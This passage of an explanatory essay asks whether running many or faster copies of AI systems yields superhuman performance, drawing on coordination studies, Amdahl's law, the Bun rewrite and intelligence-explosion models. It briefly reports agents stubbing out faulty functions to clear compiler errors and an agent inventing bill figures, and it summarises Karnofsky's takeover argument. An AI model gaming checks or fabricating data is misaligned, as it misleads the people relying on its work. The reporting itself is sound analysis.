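The researchers also found that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense, because a team has less to gain on such tasks and still has to coordinate. But the exact threshold is doubtful. The decentralized team did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. And the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

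The fixed budget limits how far these results apply when there are plenty of spare chips. An average trial used only 4,800 tokens, while GPT-5 typically used at least 100,000 on an hour-long software task. Messages between agents take up a large part of such a small budget. The experiment shows when it is worth dividing a given amount of computation among several agents, but it didn't test giving each new agent its own budget, as an operator with idle chips could.

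### Adding agents to one job

Kim and colleagues also varied team size, testing one, three, five, seven and nine agents with two of Google's Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents. With the stronger model, decentralized teams did best with fewer than seven, and centralized teams gained little from more than five.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment on building web applications. As the number of agents increased, the tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. The team's total kept rising. Because the agents work at the same time, tokens per agent are a rough guide to how long the job takes, but they don't measure the quality of the finished application.

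A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose a job takes 640,000 tokens of work, and each agent also uses 10,000 tokens to keep up with each of the other agents.

| Agents | Own share of the work | Keeping up with the others | Tokens per agent | Tokens for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 | 0 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 30,000 | 190,000 | 760,000 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
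| 16 | 40,000 | 150,000 | 190,000 | 3 million |
| 64 | 10,000 | 630,000 | 640,000 | 41 million |

The job finishes soonest with eight agents. With 64, it takes as long as with one agent and uses 64 times as many tokens. This is Brooks's law, which the software engineer Fred Brooks proposed in 1975 after seeing that adding programmers to late projects made them later. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size. The number of pairs rises from 28 with eight agents to 2,016 with 64.

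The best team size in the model depends on how many tokens it takes to keep up. If that number falls from 10,000 to 100, the best size rises from 8 to 80. An optimum of seven or eight agents therefore applies only to particular jobs and ways of organizing agents, and a job that needs very little communication can use many more.

### A job that 64 copies could share

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used up to 64 instances of Claude at a time to rewrite Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner, 2026). They translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. Sumner was the only engineer on the project and finished in 11 days. He ran about 50 workflows, each of which handed out tasks to instances in a loop. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an early version of its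 model Claude Fable 5.

The job divided well mainly because the old program already specified what the new one should do. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and an instance could translate one of them without knowing how far the other instances had got. Before starting, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. A second document covered how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. Every instance followed both documents, so the instances could make consistent choices without consulting each other. Sumner tried the process on three files before running it on the rest.

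The instances could also check their work. Bun's tests include more than a million individual checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the old and new versions. When the Rust code first failed to compile, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. Sumner's workflow sorted them by component and divided them among the 64 instances.

One instance wrote each piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that code that had compiled without errors would free the same memory twice. Copies of a model can therefore catch each other's mistakes if they have different information and instructions. However, Sumner lists 19 faults, all since fixed, that both the reviewers and the tests missed. Most came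 from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, and a writer and a reviewer with the same weights could easily both overlook such a difference.

Other parts of the work were harder to divide. Within about two minutes of the first full run, instances working in the same folder were undoing each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the instances among four separate copies of the code. Some components depended on each other in circles, and separating them first required a plan for the whole program. At one point, the instances were removing compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the instances translated all the files in about two days. None of the code worked at that stage, so most of the 11 days went into getting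 the pieces to work together.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 750 engineer-days. At most 64 instances ran at once over 11 days, for a total of no more than 704 instance-days. By his estimate, each instance therefore did at least as much in 24 hours, on average, as an engineer does in a working day. The project used 690 million output tokens, or about 920,000 per engineer-day, near the low end of the 800,000 to 8 million that GPT-5's results suggested. At list prices it cost about $165,000, or $220 per engineer-day. The comparison depends heavily on Sumner's estimate, because nobody did the job by hand.

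The new version is in use in Claude Code, where Willison found the names of 563 of its Rust files. Anthropic also reports that individual developers moved ten code packages, some of them hundreds of thousands of lines long, to new languages within a month. But these projects were all translations, where an existing program already defined the correct behavior. A team building something new has to decide what the program should do, and those decisions are much harder to divide into 1,448 separate pieces.

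### More code than software

Most software still needs human work before anyone can use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

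The gains were smaller at the stages closer to users. MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total use.

They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, with zero meaning that it can't replace it at all. Suppose a release needs coding, C, and human work such as testing and deciding what to build, H. If the two start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

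**releases = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

Raising C by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1 increases releases by 24%. Even unlimited coding would increase them by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows why a large increase in one kind of work can have little effect on the finished product.

These developers were people using AI tools, so the study doesn't measure a limit on teams of copies. If agents learn to do the testing and make the product decisions well, H can grow too. Developers with AI tools may also save their work in smaller steps, which would make coding activity look higher than it is. Total use of apps didn't rise, and better agents would find that harder to change because people have only so much time to spend on them.

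### Why twice the researchers may not mean twice the progress

Economists usually allow for diminishing returns to research with an exponent:

**speed of progress = k × Nᵏ′, with k′ between 0 and 1**

Here N is the number of researchers, k is a constant and k′ is the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 32 times as fast (1,000^0.5 ≈ 31.6). The gain depends heavily on the exponent, ranging from about 8-fold at 0.3 to 251-fold at 0.8.

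Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a simple economic model of technological progress to study what happens once AI can do all AI research. It argues that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In the usual models, adding researchers has diminishing returns, but enough of them can produce any speed of progress.

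Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks this is implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) begins with the difference between goods and ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

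Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, meaning anything that helps people or machines divide, coordinate and recombine research. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more computation at a time.

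He also considers whether a company with enough chips could try everything at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, could have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With current technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers must therefore choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Some experiments also have steps that must be done in order, and adding workers doesn't shorten that sequence.

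Trammell's model adds a ceiling to the usual formula. The amount of useful research depends on the number of researchers or the number that current methods can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, its methods can coordinate 50,000, and automation supplies a million. With an exponent of 0.5, the usual formula makes progress 32 times as fast. With the ceiling, only 50 times as many researchers do useful work, so progress is about 7 times as fast. Adding another million researchers would not speed it up further until the methods improved.

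Better parallelization technology raises the ceiling, but somebody has to develop it, and that is research too. Trammell describes three cases for a world in which AI systems do the research that improves AI:

- If the technology improves at least as fast as the amount of research effort, the ceiling never matters and the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, only later.
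- If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

He thinks that coordination has usually kept up, and that a shortage of researchers has been the more important limit. If so, historical data can't show where the ceiling is, because research has rarely reached it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes the related objection that the usual model is probably misleading when applied to far more researchers than any field has had.

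### What copies can do that people can't

Copies also have advantages over human colleagues, and Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time rise in the ceiling. A new instance can start with the same weights and context as an existing one, so it needs no training period. Instances can share code and experimental records directly. They presumably won't leave to found competing companies, as human researchers often do, and their research judgement may improve much faster than a person's.

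The exponent could also be higher for copies. A growing field of human researchers may have to recruit less talented people, which is one reason the returns to each new researcher fall. This doesn't apply to copies, which are all equally able.

But that sameness also makes copies likely to pursue the same ideas. Trammell argues that even if every instance were as clever as Einstein, they would tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of today's instances, though he doesn't measure it. He expects developers will eventually train AI teams that are more varied in their thinking than human teams.

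Mixing existing models hasn't achieved this yet. In a small trial on web research, Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams made up of different models. Centralized teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralized teams did 2 points better, and most of that gain came from the stronger member. Because the trial mixed strong models with weak ones, it is weak evidence about teams of equally able agents that think differently.

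Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT faster, and a fixed time to work on it. Fixing the time would separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of any problem to get harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the ceiling. The height of the ceiling could change forecasts a great deal. In the example of a field with 1,000 researchers, a million automated researchers would only about double the speed of progress if the ceiling were 5,000, but would achieve the full 32-fold increase if it were a million.

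## What does running faster add that more copies cannot?

When each step of a job depends on the result of the one before, a faster copy can finish the job sooner, but extra copies can't. The time saved depends on how much of the job is thinking. In one test of office work, GPT-5 wrote drafts about 90 times as fast as experts did the same tasks. Including the time a person spent checking the drafts and redoing the bad ones, the whole job went only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast.

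### Steps that depend on each other

Suppose a company wants to search a thousand archives, and each search takes one copy of an AI an hour. A thousand copies finish in an hour, while a single copy running 50 times as fast takes 20 hours.

Suppose the company wants to find a fault in a program. An engineer runs a test, studies the result and uses it to choose the next test. If this takes 40 steps of 15 minutes each, the job takes ten hours, and 999 more engineers could do little to shorten it. A copy that works 50 times as fast finishes in 12 minutes, if the tests themselves take no time. A long proof is similar, because a mathematician often can't tell which result to prove next until the previous attempt has worked or failed.

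Extra copies can shorten some chains by doing steps that may prove unnecessary. Suppose one of 1,024 changes to a program broke it. One tester can try the version in the middle, discard half the changes and repeat, which takes ten tests in a row. If 31 testers try evenly spaced versions at once, each round narrows the search to 1/32 of the remaining changes, so they finish in two rounds. They run 62 tests instead of ten but take a fifth of the time. This works because they can list the possible tests in advance, whereas a proof usually has too many possible next steps to list.

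A fast copy can also do the work of many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn. A copy running at 50 times normal speed finishes a set of separate searches as quickly as 50 ordinary copies, and it finishes a chain of steps that each depend on the last faster than they can. For the same total output, higher speed is therefore at least as useful as more copies, though fast output costs more.

### Amdahl's law

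In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. The same arithmetic applies whenever only part of a job gets faster, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to work done with AI. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times as fast:

**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)**

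Suppose a 100-day project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, people or machines. Thinking 50 times as fast cuts the 50 days of thought to one, so the project takes 51 days, about twice as fast. If 90 of the days are thinking, the project takes 11.8 days, about 8.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thought would make the first project only twice as fast and the second only 10 times as fast.

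The thinking can also include both work that divides among copies and work that doesn't. Suppose a project has 40 days of each, plus 20 days of waiting:

| | Divisible thinking | Sequential thinking | Waiting | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, normal speed | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 50 copies, normal speed | 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 60.8 |
| One copy, 50× speed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20 | 21.6 |
| 50 copies, 50× speed | 0.02 | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |

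The fast copy finishes sooner than the 50 slow ones because it also shortens the thinking that must be done in sequence. Nearly all the remaining time is then spent waiting, so adding 49 more fast copies saves less than a day.

### Claims about future speeds

Bostrom's emulation, at 10,000 to a million times human speed, is a thought experiment. Forecasts for systems more like today's are much lower. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists five things that would still limit systems working at the 10 to 100 times human speed he predicts:

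- The outside world moves at its own pace. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, as with the rules for clinical trials.
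- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

He expects AI to eventually find ways around some of these limits, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower animal experiments.

For biology, Amodei guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This is only about ten times the normal pace, even though he assumes millions of systems that are each smarter than a Nobel laureate and at least ten times as fast as a person. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which averages at least 100 years of progress per year. These views are consistent if experiments take some minimum time but many of them can run at once.

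AI 2027 projects a million copies for the end of 2027, running at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Those figures come from the summary of its compute forecast. The forecast's detailed table lists only 600,000 copies, at 430 tokens a second. If people think at 8.4 tokens a second, 430 tokens a second is about 50 times human speed, but 500 words a second would be nearly 80 times. The copies in the table also produce less than 40% of the total tokens produced by those in the summary.

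### How long agents take on real tasks

Claims about thinking speed describe how fast a model produces tokens. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison for finished jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote up tasks from their own work, which take an expert about seven hours on average. On the public set of 220 tasks, according to Lijo, experts took 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes.

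An expert then needed about 109 minutes to review the draft. Drafting and review together take 113.5 minutes, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of about 3.6 even if every draft is good enough to use. Many weren't, and when the expert redid those, the speedup was between 1.12 and 1.39, depending on how often the expert let the model try again. At a speedup of 1.12, each task takes an average of 361 minutes, which is consistent with redoing about six drafts in ten. Running GPT-5 50 times as fast would save less than five of those minutes.

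Better models should do more to close the gap than faster ones. If only one draft in ten failed, the same calculation would give a speedup of 2.6. Experts in a study may also review more carefully than a busy manager would, so the 109-minute review time could be too high for ordinary offices.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, timed 48 people and four agent systems on 16 computer tasks. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. People who handed a whole task to an AI tool were 17.7% slower than people working without one, partly because they had to check and debug the result. This slowdown is weak evidence because it comes from roughly three sessions. People used AI in only about a quarter of the recorded sessions and handed over the whole task in only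 a quarter of those.

Newer agents aren't necessarily quicker. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on the same 220 GDPval tasks. GLM 5.2, which produced the most valuable work, took 22.7 minutes on average, including failures and tool use. That is five times as long as GPT-5's drafts took, though the systems and set-ups differ. Gemma 4 31B took 7.7 minutes, while the slightly smaller Qwen3.6-27B took 51.

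In that study, experts who used AI spent about 23% less time than experts who didn't. On tasks where GLM 5.2 matched or beat an AI-assisted expert's work, it took about 84% less time than the expert. That figure excludes any time a person would spend checking GLM's work. An AI judge decided which outputs were good enough, and in a small check it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

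### Why checking stays slow

Lijo models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from missing an error. In the model, every tenfold drop in the AI's error rate shortens checking by the same number of minutes, so checking time falls much more slowly than the error rate. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes per task, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% saves another 11.5, as long as mistakes do enough harm that checking is still worthwhile.

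An AI reviewer could do the checking faster, but it may check too little. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI model checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the correct error rate, it let none through. The experiment tested only one reviewer model, so others may behave differently.

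### Waiting for tools

Before any review, an agent also has to wait for its own tools. *SPORK* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because the agent has to finish writing a command before the tool can start, and it needs the tool's result before it can decide what to do next. On a web-browsing test, the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

Researchers disagree about how much time agents spend this way. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the model accounted for only 40–45% of the time on coding tasks, with the rest going to tools and to setting up the agent's working environment. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), local tools took 39% of the time on coding. At the other extreme, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71–98% of running time to the model. Amdahl's law shows how much these differences matter if the model runs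 50 times as fast and nothing else changes:

| Work | Share of time spent on the model | Speedup of the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, including set-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 40–45% | 1.6–1.8× |
| Coding (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*) | up to 61% | up to 2.5× |
| Web browsing (*SPORK*) | 63% | 2.6× |
| Several agent tests (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*) | 71–98% | 3.3–25× |

The shares of time taken by the model and its tools depend on the kind of task, whether set-up counts, and how fast the model was to begin with. The slower the model, the smaller the tools' share. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that, on one workload, moving to a machine with a better graphics processor cut the model's share from about 88% to 77%. If the tools took equally long on both machines, the model ran about 2.2 times as fast and the whole task 1.9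 times as fast. The next doubling of the model's speed would help less, because the tools now take up more of the total time.

Operators can remove some of these delays by preparing the working environment before the agent needs it, or by running a program's tests on more computers. Giving the model itself more hardware may save little time. When Zeinali and colleagues moved Qwen3.6-27B from one H100 to eight, tasks took only 22% less time and used 3.24 times as much energy. The chips had to keep exchanging data, and the agent still had to wait for each tool in turn.

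### When speed is worth the price

Each token takes more chip time at higher speed, so a fixed stock of chips runs far fewer fast copies than slow ones. AI 2027 gives an example in which 1,000 specialised chips could run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each fast copy is 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls about 15-fold. The calculation assumes that the links between chips cause no delays, so the real loss could be larger.

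GPT-6 Astra's fast mode costs an extra $50 per million output tokens and generates them in 3.3 hours instead of 5.9, so each hour saved costs about $19. That is worth paying if an engineer on $75 an hour would otherwise sit waiting, or if a rented cluster is idle until the agent chooses the next experiment, but not for a thousand searches whose results nobody needs until morning.

Many projects need fast copies for only part of the work. In the 100-day example, one fast copy could do the sequential thinking while 50 ordinary copies did the rest. The project would still take 21.6 days, and half the thinking would cost the standard price. AI 2027 predicts that developers will shift somewhat towards running copies faster in 2028, as additional copies become less useful.

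### What a faster copy still can't do

A copy running at 50 times normal speed does in one day what an ordinary copy does in 50 days. If the ordinary copy would never have solved the problem, the fast one fails sooner. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't read the numbers in pictures of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet. A faster copy would have produced the same false spreadsheet in less time.

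A faster copy can do more reasoning before a deadline, which can improve the quality of its work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and o3 did better on GDPval with more reasoning. A faster copy can also learn from a failed attempt and try again. But these gains depend on the model using the extra time well.

METR's time horizon measures the ability to complete long tasks separately from speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts o3's 50% time horizon at about 110 minutes, meaning that o3 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, serving o3 faster wouldn't change it. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable, recovering better from mistakes, reasoning more soundly and using tools more skilfully.

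AI 2027 also forecasts that most of the acceleration in AI research will come from greater ability. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of research copies doubles and each becomes a little less than twice as fast, while the multiplier for the pace of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000 as the copies go from superhuman coders to superintelligent researchers. The multipliers are guesses, but twice as many copies at twice the speed could account for at most a fourfold rise, and the scenario's rise is 500-fold.

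## Do these trends make a collective or speed route past human level the likely one?

Developers could probably run a very large number of copies of a human-level AI system soon after building it, but numbers or speed alone aren't the most likely way past human level. Copies of today's models all lack some of the judgement that research needs, and individual models are improving quickly. Cheap copies may matter more for helping to build better models. A rough estimate from September 2026 suggests that this feedback isn't yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, though it is getting stronger.

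### The argument from copies

The argument for a collective or speed route has three premises:

- When developers first build a human-level system, they will have enough chips to run a huge number of copies.
- The cost of running each copy will keep falling.
- Operators can combine the copies, or run them faster, to achieve far more than any human organisation can.

If all three are true, superhuman performance follows soon after human-level performance, even if no single copy gets any smarter.

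Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave a version of this argument on his blog, Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. In his example, training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

**10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years**

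The computing power used to train the system could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

Karnofsky argues that a population of that size could defeat humanity if it coordinated to do so, even if the copies were no more capable than skilled people. His conclusion is about power more than intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his earlier prediction of a data centre full of fast copies, which combines numbers with speed.

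The figure of 300 million depends heavily on how much data the system is trained on. If the copies run at the speed of human thought, Karnofsky's numbers imply training on roughly 28,000 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 times as many as in the earlier example of a reused training cluster. But a developer can also run copies on chips it didn't use for training. Jason Li's projection of 33 to 171 million agents by the end of 2027 is based on chip supply, so the premise that many copies could run at once doesn't depend on Karnofsky's calculation.

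### The first systems may be expensive

Li's projection assumes that a human-level system would need about as much hardware per copy as today's leading models, but it might need far more. Forethought's report on automating AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a first system that has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. If it needed 2,000 seconds, 10 million copies would do the work of only 5,000 experts, about half the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

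Going from 5,000 experts to 10 million would take about three years and eight months at eightfold growth a year, or less if costs fall fastest at first, as prices do. Even 5,000 expert AI researchers working around the clock could make a big difference to a small field. But the step from human-level to superhuman performance could take years, and developers would probably release better models in that time.

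### What copying can't supply

Extra copies may not be able to supply research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do research when there is no score to optimise. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit to run the model, and chips for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

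They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faults on rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the original authors' early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. In one run, after a few detection methods had failed, the agent wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work.

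Both agents left more than half their credit unspent, so a shortage of computation wasn't the main problem. An AI reviewer provided to the agents rejected every draft and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

The reviewer's success suggests that an operator could benefit from copies by running a thousand attempts and having the reviewer pick the best. That would work only if some of the attempts were good and the reviewer could recognise them. The experiment doesn't show that either condition holds, because it produced only bad papers, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

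The study is also small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they already doubted runaway self-improvement was near. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, and Epoch AI's trial of newer models on its own work supports the same conclusion.

Anthropic's own data is more favourable to AI judgement. In a comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model outperformed human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing the next step in a project that people have set up may be much easier than running the whole project. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that AI progress may depend less on open-ended research than on improving things that a computer can measure. If so, copies of an AI might not need to do the open-ended research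 that their agents failed at.

### Better models may come first

Individual models have improved quickly in mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Few mathematicians, if any, could solve so many problems from such different specialities. In mathematics, a single model may have surpassed any one person's ability before anyone built a superhuman organisation out of weaker copies.

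The score could reflect better thinking, longer thinking or wider knowledge, so it isn't clear evidence of Bostrom's quality superintelligence. FrontierMath problems also have definite answers, which makes them easier to train for than open-ended research. Models may therefore pass human level through better thinking in mathematics and some kinds of programming while still needing human direction elsewhere.

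According to the argument from copies, superhuman performance would follow even if individual models stopped improving. The argument is therefore a better guide to what happens if model progress stalls soon after human level than to what is most likely. Even after a stall, experiments would still take time, and the limits Trammell describes on how many researchers can work at once would still apply. Copies could most easily outperform any human team by a wide margin on large, divisible jobs with reliable tests, like the translation of Bun.

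### Copies that build better models

Copies could also lead to superhuman AI by doing the research that produces smarter models. Eth and Davidson ask whether this could become a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving AI software at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times software performance doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

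As software improves, the same chips can do more research, but further improvements also get harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress speeds up, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

| r | First five doublings, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
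| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 days |

When r is 0.7, the software still doubles five times in ten months, becoming 32 times as good, even though progress slows throughout. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes fast research from self-amplifying research. In its simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing whether it is self-amplifying. A million copies could therefore make AI research very fast for a year even as progress slows.

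Eth and Davidson estimate r from the history of software. An Epoch AI analysis gives 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for solving a type of logic problem. These figures cover only efficiency. After allowing for new abilities and for gains from better prompting and tools, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. A follow-up model by Davidson and Houlden adds diminishing returns to parallel labour.

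### Experiments use the same chips

These estimates draw on data from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. Researchers may have found better algorithms largely because they could run more and bigger experiments each year. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and other work besides the final training of its products. If a company uses some of this computing power to run AI researchers, it has less left to test their ideas.

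Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. They add that small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as they did for some properties of GPT-4 using less than a thousandth of its computation. AI researchers could also think longer about which experiments to run and stop the unpromising ones early. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 when the stock of chips stays fixed, a range that includes both an explosion and a slowdown.

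Training time is another limit, since a frontier model can take months to train. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and put the remaining tenfold gain into a bigger model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it, but developers can keep shortening training while building bigger models only if efficiency keeps improving enough to allow both.

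Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra thinking can replace experiments, using AI companies' past spending on staff and computing. Extra thinking seems to replace experiments easily if each experiment is assumed to take a fixed amount of computation, but it hardly helps if experiments have to grow along with frontier models. The data came from only four companies and don't establish which assumption is right.

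### Will the growth last?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the growth assumptions behind arguments of this kind. He thinks fast growth usually can't continue through the many rounds of improvement an intelligence explosion needs, because good ideas get harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and physical resources run out. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess. He concludes that such an unusual prediction needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

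The rising difficulty of finding ideas doesn't refute Eth and Davidson, because r already includes it. Engineers needed more and more effort to improve computer chips, yet by Davidson's estimate the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of research spending. Chip progress differed from AI progress in that better chips didn't automatically supply more chip engineers. Thorstad has a stronger case on how long the growth would last. Even if r is above 1 today, it may not stay there, and Eth and Davidson agree that it must eventually fall. They see no reason to expect the limit to be just above human level, which is a fair reply but not evidence that the limit is far away.

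A more immediate concern is that AI agents may so far find only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) examines this idea by comparing an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The Decoder describes a METR test in which six models tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT after human contributors had already made it 33 times as fast. The models could spend up to $10,000 each on computing and made only small contributions. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. In another project on the same task, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat its human baseline.

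### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback has to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

**returns to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1**

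They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. The index is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to it, whatever the starting score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again. The paper puts the threshold at about 15% more research effort per point. (With exact compounding it is nearer 17%.)

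This answers part of Thorstad's objection about steady gains. Exponential growth in efficiency produces steady gains on the index, but those gains can still sustain an acceleration if each additional point raises research productivity enough.

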